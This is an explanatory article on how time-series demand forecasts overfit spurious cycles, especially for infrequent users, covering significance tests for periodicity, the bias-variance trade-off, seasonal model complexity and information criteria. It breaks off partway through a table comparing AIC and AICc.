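# Overfitting in time-series demand models: why forecasts built on cycles fail for infrequent users

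## What overfitting means for a demand forecast

A demand forecast estimates how much of something people will buy, book or ride over a coming period. Retailers use these forecasts to order stock, and transport operators use them to schedule vehicles. Many forecasts rely on a repeating cycle, such as sales that peak every Saturday or every December, or a customer who comes back about every three weeks. These forecasts are prone to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in past data, the part that arose by chance and will not repeat, as if it were a pattern. Overfitting is easy to miss because it makes the model match past data more closely even as its forecasts of new data get worse.

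### A false weekday habit

Suppose a user of a delivery service has no weekly habit, and each order is equally likely to fall on any day, regardless of earlier orders. How often would three of the user's four orders still fall on a Tuesday and look like a habit?

Four orders can fall on the days of the week in 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 equally likely ways. In 24 of these, exactly three orders fall on Tuesday, since any of the four orders can be the exception and it can fall on any of the six other days. In one more, all four fall on Tuesday. The same 25 ways exist for each day, and no two days can both have three of the four orders, so the total is 7 × 25 = 175, or 7.3% of 2,401. Among 10,000 users who order at random, about 729 will therefore appear to have a day-of-the-week habit that they don't have.

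People tend to overlook the factor of seven. Three or more Tuesdays would occur by chance only 1% of the time, so a forecaster who had named Tuesday before looking would have fair evidence for it. A program that scans each history for its busiest day checks all seven days, so it will find a cluster like this by chance about 7% of the time.

A model that forecasts that each of the 729 users will order next on their busiest day of the week matches 76% of their past orders. It is right about the next order for only about 104 of them, or one in seven, which is no better than picking a day at random. The rule also overfits when it is applied to all 10,000 users, not just those with striking histories. It matches 43% of their past orders on average, but only 14% of their next ones.

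Real weekly habits do exist. *Detecting Routines* (Dew, Ascarza and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,000 customers of Via, a New York ridesharing company, and split each customer's ride requests into a routine part, which recurs at the same hours each week, and a random part. Before sorting the routines into types, the study kept only the 1,042 customers with at least five estimated routine rides over 38 weeks, so that the routines would be meaningful. The cut-off of five is a judgement, not the result of a test, but it addresses the right problem, because four orders are too few to tell a real Tuesday customer from an accidental one. A few more orders make the distinction much easier. If a user places eight orders on random days, the chance that at least six of them, the same three-quarters share, fall on one weekday is only 0.13%.

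### The parts of a forecast

A demand series is a record of demand in successive periods of equal length, such as days or months. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, points out that firms mostly have sales data, which understate demand whenever stock runs out. A user's history is the same kind of record for one person or account, and for an infrequent user most periods are empty. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Noise is the variation left after accounting for the level of demand, any trend and any repeating pattern.

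A parameter is a number that the fitting procedure estimates from the data. A plain historical average has one parameter, and a separate average for each weekday has seven. The busiest-day rule has many more, though it looks simpler than either. It estimates one weekday per user, so for 10,000 users it estimates 10,000 parameters from 40,000 orders.

A baseline forecast is a simple forecast that a more elaborate one should beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, from the same textbook, gives three: the historical mean, the naive forecast (repeat the last value) and the seasonal naive forecast (repeat the value from the same point in the last cycle). These can be hard to beat. The chapter cites a finding by the forecaster Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts in use did no better than the naive one. Where demand is only noise around a steady level, the historical mean is the best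 possible forecast.

### Three kinds of cycle

People who forecast demand use "cycle" for three different things, and each gives noise a different way in.

The forecaster knows the period of calendar seasonality beforehand, either seven days or twelve months. Fitting the model only requires estimating demand at each point in the week or year.

A model may instead estimate the period of its curve from the data. *Individual Bus Trip Chain Prediction and Pattern Identification Considering Similarities* (2024) describes an earlier study that ran a period-detection method on the records of individual subway users. Most had a period of seven days, and some had one of two to six days. A five-day cycle could be real, for example if the user is a shift worker. It could also be the best of many accidental matches, since a search over candidate periods, like a search over weekdays, can find a pattern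 by chance.

The third thing is one customer's repurchase gap, the usual time between their purchases. The gap is counted from the last purchase rather than set by the calendar, so one late order delays every expected date after it. According to *Ticking Away the Moments*, most statistical models of customer behaviour assume that purchases happen at random, and accounting for regular timing improves estimates of whether a customer is still active.

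Textbooks use "cyclical" in a fourth sense. *Time series components* uses it for rises and falls of no fixed length, such as booms and recessions. A cycle model repeats a fixed period or a usual gap, so it does not capture these.

### In-sample and held-out error

In-sample error is a model's error on the data used to fit it. Held-out error is its error on held-out data, which the forecaster uses only to test forecasts, not to fit or choose the model. For users who order at random, the busiest-day rule misses 57% of orders in-sample and 86% in held-out data.

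The data held out to test a demand forecast should come after the data used to fit it. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* follows this order, testing simple methods on a later period using only information from the earlier one. A rolling-origin test repeats this from several successive dates. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, made it a principle not to choose a time-series model by its in-sample fit.

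Some statisticians call the error on the fitting data "training error" and use "in-sample prediction error" for the error on new observations taken at the same inputs, such as new Tuesdays in place of the old ones. Others use "in-sample" for the error on the fitting data itself, so readers need to check which meaning applies.

A model overfits when added detail lowers its in-sample error but raises its held-out error. A gap between the two errors does not by itself prove overfitting, because every model with fitted parameters has one.

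### How large the gap should be

For one family of models the expected gap has an exact formula. A linear model forecasts with a weighted sum of known inputs, and least squares chooses the weights that make the squared errors on past data as small as possible. With d fitted parameters, n observations and noise of variance s²,

expected held-out squared error − expected in-sample squared error = 2ds²/n.

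Each past observation is part pattern and part noise, and a model fits some of both. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives a general rule for the expected gap between a model's error on the data used to fit it and its error on new outcomes at the same inputs. The gap is 2/n times the sum, over all n observations, of the covariance between an observation and its own fitted value. This covariance measures how strongly each observation influences its own fitted value. For least squares with d parameters and noise variance s², the sum is exactly ds². The gap therefore grows as parameters are added, because the model can fit more of the noise, and shrinks as observations are added, because each one has less influence on the fit.

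The 2 is there because fitted noise does harm on both sides. If the model can represent the true pattern, the in-sample error averages s²(1 − d/n) and the error on new data s²(1 + d/n). Suppose daily demand has no weekly pattern at all, and a forecaster fits either one overall average or seven weekday averages:

| Model and data | In-sample error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| One average, 4 weeks | 0.96s² | 1.04s² |
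| Seven weekday averages, 4 weeks | 0.75s² | 1.25s² |
| One average, 52 weeks | 0.997s² | 1.003s² |
| Seven weekday averages, 52 weeks | 0.98s² | 1.02s² |

With four weeks of data, the weekday model fits the past 22% better than the plain average but forecasts the following period 21% worse. With a year of data, the difference hardly matters.

The formula assumes that errors are squared, that the noise is independent across observations and has constant variance, and that the forecaster chose the d inputs before looking at the data. The model need not be correct, since a wrong shape adds equally to both errors. The new observations must also have the same inputs as the old ones. Weekday averages meet this condition because the next four weeks contain the same weekdays as the last four, but a trend line does not, because next month is later than every date used to fit it. For new inputs drawn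 at random from the same population, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the error of least squares is at least as large as at the old inputs, which makes 2ds²/n a minimum. Real demand also tends to break the noise assumptions, because busy days follow busy days and large accounts vary more than small ones. For these reasons, the formula is best treated as a rough estimate.

The direction of the gap carries over to nonlinear models more readily than the formula for its size. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) states that if a procedure minimises a loss on its training data, its expected test error is at least as large as its expected training error, provided that both datasets come independently from the same source. For the size, *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani,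 2024) starts from a classical substitute for d, the effective degrees of freedom, which is the same sum of covariances divided by s². With this substitute, the formula holds for any fitting method, as long as the inputs stay the same. Searching for the best period adds to the effective degrees of freedom, even though only one period appears in the finished model.

Effective degrees of freedom are less useful for judging very large models. A model that passes through every past point has as many effective degrees of freedom as there are points, whether its predictions between them are sensible or wild. In an illustration by Patil and colleagues with 100 observations and up to 300 inputs, the model that predicted new cases best had more inputs than observations. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to overfitting in a neural network, though a good one for weekday averages.

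### Conditions that widen the gap

Demand models are likely to overfit when they are too detailed, when each user has too few events, and when demand is concentrated in a few users.

Adding a cycle to a model can make its forecasts worse even when the cycle is real. Kolassa (2016), in *Simplicity in forecasting*, simulated 10,000 monthly series with a true yearly pattern, using twelve months for fitting and twelve for testing. The pattern added at most 16 units to a base of 140, while the noise had a standard deviation of 30. A model with the correct seasonal shape fitted the past better than a flat average did, but it did not forecast better in any of the twelve test months, because estimating the strength of the pattern reduced accuracy more than leaving the pattern out did. Kolassa gives weekday patterns in slow-selling products as a practical example.

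An example with real data is harder to interpret. *Causal models and predictors*, another chapter of the textbook, forecasts a year of monthly sales from advertising spending, with an average absolute error of 1,954. Adding eleven parameters for the months raised the error by about a third, to 2,590. But the model had more than fifteen years of history, and with that much data, eleven useless parameters should increase a typical error by only about 3%. The monthly pattern may have changed, or twelve test months may have been too few to judge by.

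When each user has only a few events, n is small for every user-specific parameter. *Know your time series* warns that with too little data, the risk of finding false seasonality far exceeds the risk of missing real seasonality. One defence is to require a minimum record before accepting a pattern. *TimeRSI* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes corrections for a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on many time series and applied to new ones without refitting. For July 4, 2024, the uncorrected model gave a median forecast of 195 orders from a customer who placed none. The agent's rule sets holiday forecasts to zero, but only for a series with at least four past holiday observations, at least 80% of them zero. A record of three out of four, like the Tuesday user's, would not meet that threshold.

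When a few customers dominate demand, a sales record can contain less independent evidence than its length suggests. If one customer accounts for half of a product's demand, two years of total sales largely reflect that customer's decisions, and a monthly peak may come from one purchasing department's routine. Forecast errors for many small customers partly cancel, while an error for the large one stays in the total. Regular use can also be concentrated among a few people. *Estimating the potential shift from conventional public transport to flexible services* (2022) cites a study in which only 35–40% of train boardings were regular, and as few as 17% of users made them. A cycle fitted to all boardings would mostly describe that minority. Models trained on many series at once can also favour the large ones. *SPADE-S* (2025) attributes the poor results of deep-learning forecasters on small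 and sparse series partly to loss functions that do this. Such a model may overfit the noise in heavy users' demand and still fit infrequent users badly.

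## Testing whether a cycle is real

Before fitting a cycle model, a forecaster needs evidence that the cycle exists. Measures of periodicity are almost never exactly zero, even for data with no cycle. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far the measured value exceeds what chance alone would produce, and the highest value expected by chance rises with the number of periods the forecaster tries.

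### How forecasters look for a cycle

The autocorrelation of daily demand at lag 7 is the correlation between each day's demand and demand seven days earlier. A weekly cycle raises the autocorrelation at lags 7, 14 and 21 above its level at the lags in between. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price* (2025) found significant autocorrelations at multiples of seven days in the daily average Nordic electricity price. Comparing lag 7 with its neighbours helps distinguish a weekly cycle from slow drift in demand, which raises the autocorrelation at lags 6, 7 and 8. In pure noise, about 95% of autocorrelations fall within 2/√n of zero, where n is the number of observations, so a value of 0.35 from four weeks of daily data is within the range expected from chance.

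A periodogram shows how much of the variance a sine wave explains at each of many candidate periods. The forecaster fits each wave by least squares, with one parameter for its height and one for its timing. The candidates are usually the periods that fit a whole number of times into the record, and with an odd number of observations, their shares of the variance add up to exactly 100%. Schuster coined the word "periodogram" in 1898 in *On the Investigation of Hidden Periodicities*. The method has worked well in astronomy. In 1924, Whittaker and Robinson described a star's brightness almost completely with two waves, of 24 and 29 days. Pollock, who gives this example in *Topics in Time-Series Analysis*, adds that attempts to find hidden cycles in economic data have been less successful.

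Seasonal strength comes from a decomposition, which splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder:

seasonal strength = 1 − variance of remainder ÷ variance of (seasonal pattern + remainder).

A seasonal strength near 1 means that the seasonal pattern accounts for almost all the movement around the trend. But a decomposition will fit a seasonal pattern to any series, even random noise. In three years of monthly noise with no trend, the twelve monthly means explain 11/35 of the variance on average, which gives a seasonal strength of 0.31.

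### What a search finds in pure noise

Suppose a forecaster has 51 weekly sales figures that are pure noise around a steady level. The periodogram has 25 candidate periods, from 51 weeks down to just over two. No period is better than any other, so each explains 4% of the variance on average.

Fisher (1929), in *Tests of significance in harmonic analysis*, set out that the squared height of each wave in normally distributed noise follows an exponential distribution. The largest of 25 such values averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25 = 3.8 times the mean, so the best period explains about 15% of the variance. The second best explains 11% and the third 9%. A model with the best three cycles therefore explains about 36% of the variance in a series that contains no cycle.

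Those three cycles explain none of the variation over the next 51 weeks, and their rises and falls add to the error. If the noise variance stays the same, the squared error is about 1.36 times that variance, compared with 0.64 in-sample. Three periods chosen before looking at the data would have explained only 12% of the in-sample variance and raised the later error to 1.12. The model has six wave parameters either way, but searching for the best periods gives it about 18 effective degrees of freedom.

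Testing each period separately still often finds false cycles. With 25 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false cycle is 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%. The chance rises to about 83% when the tests use shares of variance from a single record, because one large peak leaves less variance for the others, which spreads the false findings over more series.

### Fisher's test for the largest peak

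Fisher compared the largest peak with the largest peak that noise would produce. His test statistic, g, is the largest periodogram value divided by the sum of all the values, so it is the share of variance that the best-fitting period explains.

Its distribution follows from a picture. The shares of 25 independent exponential values behave like the pieces of a stick of length 1 that someone breaks at 24 random points. The leftmost piece is longer than x only if all 24 breaks fall to the right of x, which has probability (1 − x)²⁴. By symmetry, every other piece has the same chance. Adding up the 25 chances gives

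P(g > x) ≈ 25(1 − x)²⁴.

The sum counts some cases twice, since two pieces can both be longer than x, but near the 5% level the correction is negligible. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives x = 0.228, so the best of 25 periods must explain about 23% of the variance to count as evidence of a cycle. A single period chosen in advance needs to explain only 12%. In noise, the best period explains 15% on average, which would pass the test for a period chosen in advance but is well below the 23% that Fisher's test requires.

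According to the notes for an R function, *harmonic analysis test*, a peak cannot be significant if a larger one is not. Quinn (2021), in *Fisher's g Revisited*, describes two weaknesses of the test that Whittle noted in 1952. It can miss a weak cycle whose frequency lies between two of the candidates, and it assumes that the noise is independent from one observation to the next. When the period is known, using a record that spans a whole number of cycles can fix the first problem. For example, the frequency of a weekly cycle falls between candidates in a 30-day record but matches one in a 28-day record.

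The data for an individual user are usually order dates. Schuster calculated that n events at random times will appear to form a wave whose height averages 1.77/√n times the average rate. To be reasonably certain that a cycle was real, he wanted a wave about three times that high, which random events produce less than once in 1,000 trials. By this standard, detecting a cycle that peaks 1% above the average takes about 283,000 events. A user with 100 orders would need a peak 53% above their average rate. A user with four orders would need a wave with a height of 2.66 times the average rate, but even four orders at exactly the same point in the week give a height of only twice that rate. The formula is rough for so few events, but the conclusion agrees with the weekday example.

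Orders that come in bursts are weaker evidence of a cycle than the same number of independent orders. Schuster showed that if events arrive in groups of m, the peak height expected from chance is √m times larger. Three items bought on one shopping trip should therefore count as one event.

### Cycles that averaging creates

These thresholds all assume independent observations, and Schuster warned that this condition seldom holds. For example, high air pressure today makes high pressure tomorrow more likely. In 1927, Eugen Slutsky and George Udny Yule each showed that this kind of dependence can produce convincing cycles from random numbers. Statisticians now call this the Slutsky–Yule effect.

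In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) calculated moving sums of ten successive digits, using the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery. The sums rose and fell in waves, and Slutzky plotted them beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877 to show the resemblance. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits. In general, sums of n values taken k steps apart share n − k values, so their correlation is (n − k)/n. A high sum therefore tends to follow another high sum, which is why random digits can produce a series that moves in waves.

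Slutzky then summed the sums. In one stretch of the result, waves of roughly equal length continued for six periods. Such patterns eventually broke up, and others with different timing replaced them. A short record might have included only the regular stretch.

Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, imagined boys pelting a pendulum with peas. The pendulum keeps its natural period, but each hit changes the size and timing of every later swing. Yule simulated a series with a true period of 10 steps, and single waves lasted from 8.57 to 11.29 steps. The first fifteen waves averaged 10.185 steps and the next fifteen averaged 9.850. Yule doubted that any method could avoid a large margin of error with only 10 or 15 periods of such data. A customer's repurchase gaps can vary in the same way around a real cycle, and a forecast tied to fixed dates will then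 drift out of step with the purchases.

The averaging may happen in the economy or in the analyst's calculations. *Chancing an interpretation* (Barnett, 2006) separates a "real" from a "statistical" interpretation of Slutzky's hypotheses along these lines. The statistical version arises easily in demand forecasting because people often smooth usage data to make a chart readable and then look for cycles in the smoothed line.

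The search for a cycle should use raw data, because smoothing can create a false one. Replacing each value in the 51 weeks of noise with a four-week moving average gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.75. Averaging removes most of the short waves and leaves the long ones nearly intact, so the seven longest candidate periods, all above seven weeks, account for about 84% of the variance instead of 28%. With so much of the variance in so few periods, the largest peak will usually pass Fisher's 23% threshold. The forecaster could then find a significant ten-week cycle that exists only in the moving average. A seven-day average of daily data also removes any true weekly cycle.

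### A weekday effect in share prices

Dependence between successive values can also produce a false pattern at a calendar period chosen in advance, such as the week. Bariviera, Plastino and Judge (2018), in *Spurious seasonality detection*, simulated series of 2,000 five-day weeks with no weekday effect. They ranked the five days of each week from lowest value to highest, then tested whether all 120 possible rankings were equally common. With independent noise, a 5% test rejected equal frequency in 50 of 1,000 series, as expected. With long memory, where high values tend to follow high values over long stretches, it did so in 348 series when the memory was mild and 996 when it was somewhat stronger.

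The same study examined daily returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1966 to 2017. Monday had the lowest return in 637 of 2,710 weeks, compared with the 542 expected if all five weekdays were equally likely to come lowest. A test of whether they were equally likely gave a statistic of 36.2, and anything above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. When Bariviera and colleagues shuffled the returns into random order and repeated the test, the statistic fell to 4.5.

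They conclude that long memory produces part of the weekday effect. The shuffle cannot show this, because it removes any real weekday effect along with the memory. The Monday counts also fit the explanation badly. Because the simulated noise is symmetric, memory that makes a day come lowest unusually often must also make it come highest unusually often, but Monday came highest in 532 weeks, slightly fewer than expected. With mild memory, the test of which day comes lowest gave a false result in only 95 of 1,000 simulations, even though the simulated memory was stronger than the exchange's.

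The Monday effect was probably real for a time and then disappeared. Between 1966 and 1977, Monday had the lowest return of the week in 182 of 610 weeks, compared with 122 expected by chance. Between late 2012 and 2017, it had the lowest return in 47 of 270 weeks, compared with 54 expected. A model fitted to the whole record would still have forecast low Monday returns.

### Testing thousands of users

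Testing each user for a cycle repeats the search problem on a larger scale. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 users have a real habit, and a test at the 5% significance level detects 400 of them. The test will also flag about 475 of the 9,500 users who order at random, so more than half of the habits it finds will be false.

False-discovery control limits that proportion. The standard method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, works on p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no cycle. The forecaster sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

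k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k/m,

then accepts the first k users as having a cycle. If the tests are independent, on average no more than a fraction q of the accepted cycles will be false. With 10,000 users and q = 5%, accepting 300 users requires a p-value of at most 0.0015 from each. About 14 of the 9,500 random users would get through, or just under 5% of the 300.

Sparse histories may be unable to produce p-values that small. For a user with four orders, the strongest possible weekday pattern is all four on the same day, which has a p-value of 7/2,401, or 0.0029. If all 10,000 users have four orders, the method accepts none of them unless at least 584 have this perfect record. Chance alone would produce about 29, so a company that finds 200 has good evidence that some of its customers have weekday habits, but the method would not accept any of the 200 at the 5% level.

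### A procedure for testing a cycle

1. Write down the plausible periods before looking at the data, with a reason for each, such as the working week or a monthly payday. In the 51-week example, cutting the candidates from 25 to two lowers the share of variance that the best one must explain from 23% to about 14%.

2. Require at least three complete cycles for a calendar period. With two, the whole case rests on a single repetition. A period estimated from the data needs far more, since Yule considered even 10 or 15 cycles too few for a precise answer when the timing drifts.

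3. Shuffle the raw data as a placebo. Put the observations in random order 999 times and repeat the whole search on each shuffled copy, including any smoothing and the choice of the best period. If b copies produce a peak at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000. This accounts for the search without any formula, and it exposes cycles that smoothing created, because the shuffled copies will contain them too. A low p-value shows only that the order of the data matters, which could be due to slow drift. To rule that out, run the search again on simulated noise that has no cycle but the same correlation between neighbouring values as the real series.

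4. Check that the cycle repeats in a later period, with its length and timing unchanged. In pure noise, the best of 25 periods comes first again in an independent record only 4% of the time. The later record should cover several cycles, because accidental waves like Slutzky's can last for six. It also has to be a single check, since choosing the best of many models on the later data starts a new search.

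### What a pre-test costs when it misses a real cycle

Seasonality tests usually have "non-seasonal" as the null hypothesis. *Mortality Forecasting under Climate Risk* (2025) applies three such tests, the QS, Friedman and Kruskal–Wallis tests. A non-significant result can therefore mean either that the series has no cycle or that the record is too short to show one.

This matters when software uses the test as a gate and allows a seasonal model only for series that pass. The benchmark methods in the M4 forecasting competition worked this way. Their rule requires three complete cycles, and then an autocorrelation at the seasonal lag m that is larger in size than

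1.645 × √[(1 + 2(r₁² + … + rₘ₋₁²))/n],

where r₁ to rₘ₋₁ are the autocorrelations at shorter lags. Including them guards against mistaking general dependence for seasonality, but a smooth seasonal pattern creates strong autocorrelation at short lags by itself. A perfect yearly sine wave in monthly data, with no noise at all, fails the test after three cycles. Its autocorrelation at lag 12 is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.78. It passes after four cycles, with 0.75 against 0.70.

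Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured how much such a gate worsened forecasts in a simulation that compared TimesFM-3, a Google foundation model, with classical methods. In one version, the classical methods could use a yearly period only if the series passed the M4 test. Some series had a real yearly pattern but just 24 months of history, too little for the test, so the rule treated them all as non-seasonal. Without its period, the seasonal naive forecast became a plain naive forecast, and its scaled error rose from 1.09 to 4.26. The error for AutoARIMA, which automatically selects a model from a standard family, stayed at 2.30 because with only two cycles of data it was already falling back on non-seasonal models.

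The gate made AutoARIMA look better by making the seasonal naive forecast, which had been the best method, much less accurate. AutoARIMA's error on these series was about 2.1 times that of the best method without the gate and 1.6 times with it, although its own forecasts were no more accurate.

Forecasting with a cycle that doesn't exist adds less error than missing a strong one that does. On pure noise, a seasonal naive forecast has about twice the squared error of a long-run average, so its typical error is about 1.4 times as large. In the simulation, missing the yearly pattern made the error nearly four times as large. When the calendar gives good reason to expect a strong cycle and the record is short, the forecaster should keep the seasonal naive forecast as a candidate even if the series fails a test for seasonality. The case for keeping it is weaker when the cycle is weak. In Kolassa's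 simulation, leaving out a real pattern did no harm. Spare parts may need no seasonal model. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) flagged at most 5.3% of the series in an industrial panel as seasonal in *Accuracy Is Not Service*.

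## Choosing how detailed a cycle model can be

Even a real cycle may not be worth modelling, because the forecaster has to estimate its shape from a noisy record. A model needs enough detail to capture demand that returns every week or year, but with too much it also repeats the noise. The right amount depends on how strong the cycle is relative to the noise and how many complete cycles the record contains.

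### Bias, variance and noise

The expected squared error of a forecast on new data has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise variance.

Bias and variance describe the forecasts we would get by fitting the same model to many records of the same length from the same source. Bias is the difference between the average of these forecasts and the true expected demand. If demand really peaks in December, a model that forecasts the same average for every month is biased in December, and a longer record won't remove that bias. Variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one record to another. A December forecast based on a single past December has no bias if the pattern is stable, but it has a large variance because it repeats whatever happened that month. The noise variance comes from randomness in the new observation, so no forecast can reduce it.

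Adding detail to a cycle model usually lowers its bias and raises its variance. Adding a seasonal pattern improves the forecast only if it reduces squared bias by more than it increases variance.

### Kolassa's simulation worked through

In Kolassa's simulation, a correct seasonal model forecast less accurately than a flat average. The set-up is simple enough to calculate the expected errors by hand. The noise has a standard deviation of 30, so its variance is 900. The seasonal effect rises from 0 in January to 16 in June and July, then falls back to 0 in December. Its variance over the year is 29.9, about one-thirtieth of the noise variance.

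With 12 months of history, each parameter fitted by least squares raises the expected error on new data by 900/12 = 75 and lowers the in-sample error by the same amount. The flat average has one parameter, and missing the seasonal pattern adds 29.9 to both of its errors. Its expected error is therefore 900 − 75 + 29.9 = 855 in-sample and 900 + 75 + 29.9 = 1,005 on new data.

Kolassa's correct model takes the shape of the pattern as known and estimates a base level and a multiplier for the shape. It has no bias, but its two parameters give errors of 750 and 1,050. The same arithmetic applies to two models that were not in the simulation, one that fits a single smooth yearly wave and one that fits a separate value for each month.

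| Model | Parameters | In-sample error | Error on new data | History needed to beat the flat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat average | 1 | 855 | 1,005 | – |
| Known shape, fitted size | 2 | 750 | 1,050 | 31 months |
| One smooth yearly wave | 3 | 677 | 1,127 | 64 months |
| Twelve free monthly values | 12 | 0 | 1,800 | 28 years |

The ranking on new data is the reverse of the in-sample ranking. With one year of history, the model with twelve free values is the seasonal naive forecast, since it repeats last year's value for each month. It fits the past perfectly, but its error on new data is twice the noise variance.

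The correct model fails because a year of data is too little to estimate the size of the pattern accurately. The true multiplier is 1, but its estimate has a standard deviation of 1.58. In about 26% of series the estimate is negative, which turns the pattern upside down and puts the lowest forecasts in midsummer. In every month, estimating the multiplier adds about 2.5 times as much variance as it removes in squared bias. The added error is largest in the months when the pattern is furthest from its average, which is consistent with Kolassa's finding that the correct model was worse in January, June, July and December.

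### How many cycles a pattern needs

With n observations and noise variance s², each extra parameter adds s²/n to the expected error on new data. A free pattern over m seasons, such as 12 months or 7 weekdays, has m − 1 more parameters than a flat average. If the record contains K complete cycles, n is m × K, so the pattern pays only if

pattern variance > s² × (m − 1)/(m × K), or roughly s²/K.

The number of cycles needed depends mainly on the ratio of the pattern's standard deviation to the noise's. A pattern whose standard deviation is half that of the noise needs about four cycles, and one whose standard deviation is a fifth needs about 25. The number of seasons hardly matters, because each seasonal value is an average of K observations whether the cycle has 7 seasons or 12.

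For Kolassa's series, the rule gives 825/29.9 = 27.6, so the twelve free values need 28 years of data. Few products stay on sale that long or keep the same yearly pattern throughout. If the forecaster already knows the shape of that pattern, the model needs only one extra parameter, and 31 months of data are enough.

Rules that give only a minimum length don't account for how noisy the series is. Exponential smoothing updates its estimates of level, trend and season after each observation, giving recent data more weight. *Know your time series* gives 17 months as the minimum for using it with a monthly season, and says that noisy series need much more. The 17 months come from *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007), which warns that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates of the season. *Forecasting very short time series*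 likewise finds no justification for the popular minimum of 30 observations.

The break-even rule requires an estimate of the pattern variance, but the variance of the fitted seasonal averages is too high because noise adds s² × (m − 1)/(m × K) to it on average. This addition equals the break-even amount, so the pattern looks worth using only if the variance of the fitted averages is at least twice that amount. For three years of monthly data without a trend, this threshold corresponds to a measured seasonal strength of about 0.48, compared with an average of 0.31 for pure noise.

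For an infrequent user, the rule can be stated in orders instead of cycles. Suppose orders arrive independently, at a rate that depends only on the weekday. The variance of a day's orders then equals their mean, and the length of the record cancels out. A free weekday pattern pays only if

number of orders > (m − 1)/c²,

where c is the standard deviation of the weekday rates divided by their average. Take a user who is twice as likely to order on each weekend day as on each working day. For this user c² is 0.123, so seven separate weekday rates need at least 49 orders before they beat a flat rate. At one order a month, that takes four years. A model with just two rates, one for weekends and one for working days, needs only 11 orders.

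### Seasonal dummies and Fourier terms

The most direct way to write a seasonal pattern is with seasonal dummies, which give each season its own parameter. They can represent any shape. The alternative is to build the pattern from waves, called Fourier terms:

s(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)], for n = 1 to N.

Here P is the period and N is the number of cosine–sine pairs. The first pair makes one wave per cycle, the second makes two, and so on. A smaller N therefore gives a smoother pattern. Each pair has two parameters, which set the height and timing of its wave. A full set of Fourier terms is equivalent to a full set of dummies. Pollock writes out the quarterly case in *Time Series and Forecasting*, where a level, one pair and one alternating term give four parameters for four quarters.

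Fourier terms need fewer parameters when the true pattern is smooth. In Kolassa's series, the first sine-cosine pair captures 95% of the pattern's variance with two parameters instead of eleven, which cuts the history needed from 28 years to 64 months. Fourier terms are a poor choice for a sharp peak. If a product sells more in December and is flat for the rest of the year, one pair captures only 18% of the pattern's variance, while a single December dummy captures all of it.

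Many business forecasters encounter Fourier terms through Prophet, an open-source forecasting package from Facebook. In *Forecasting at Scale*, Taylor and Letham (2017) found that ten sine-cosine pairs for a yearly cycle and three for a weekly one work well for most problems, and Prophet uses these numbers as defaults. The weekly default has six parameters, which makes it as flexible as a separate value for each weekday. The yearly default has twenty. With one year of daily data and independent noise, fitting those twenty freely adds 20/365, or 5.5%, of the noise variance to the error. With one year of weekly data, it adds 38%. Monthly data can distinguish only eleven seasonal parameters, fewer than the yearly default has.

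According to Prophet's documentation, reproduced in Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, the package fits yearly and weekly cycles by default only when the series is more than two cycles long. The developers' own example shows why this limit is useful. Taylor and Letham report that their model for forecasting the number of events people created on Facebook slightly overfitted the yearly pattern when it had only one year of data.

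### Penalties on the size of the pattern

A forecaster can also keep all the seasonal parameters and limit their size. Ridge regression does this by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero, which adds bias and reduces variance. The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, and it can set some coefficients to exactly zero.

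In Kolassa's series, the best ridge penalty for the known shape is λ = 900. It reduces the estimated multiplier to 28% of its least-squares value and brings the error on new data to 996, compared with 1,005 for the flat average and 1,050 for the unpenalised model. The in-sample error rises from 750 to 804. With twelve free monthly values, the best penalty keeps only 3.5% of each month's deviation from the average, and the error on new data falls from 1,800 to 1,004, almost the same as the flat average. A penalty can prevent most of the harm from excess detail, but it cannot recover a weak pattern from one year of data. Most of the improvement over the flat average comes from knowing the shape, which might be estimated from the total sales of similar products.

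Choosing λ is harder in practice, because the best value depends on the true strength of the pattern. Taylor and Letham note that there is probably too little history to choose Prophet's penalties by testing different values, so the package relies on defaults and analysts' judgement. *Package ‘prophet’* (Taylor and Letham, 2021) lists a default of 10 for the setting that controls the seasonal penalty, and smaller values dampen the season. This default is very loose. Prophet divides a series by its largest value before fitting, so a setting of 10 allows seasonal swings several times larger than that value. The default may therefore not prevent overfitting when the history is short.

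### What AICc does with a short record

Automatic forecasting software usually fits several models and compares them with an information criterion, which adds a charge for each parameter to a measure of in-sample fit. The most common are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and its small-sample version (AICc):

AIC = −2 log(L) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model, and k is the number of parameters, including the noise variance. The software chooses the model with the lowest value. With normally distributed noise, −2 log(L) is n times the logarithm of the in-sample squared error, plus a constant. The last term of AICc grows rapidly as k approaches n, so it matters most for short records.

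The table compares criteria for choosing between a seasonal model with twelve monthly averages and a model with one flat average. For each criterion, it shows the ratio of pattern variance to noise variance above which that criterion typically selects the seasonal model.

| Monthly history | Break-even for squared error | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.46 | 0.29 | 4.6 |
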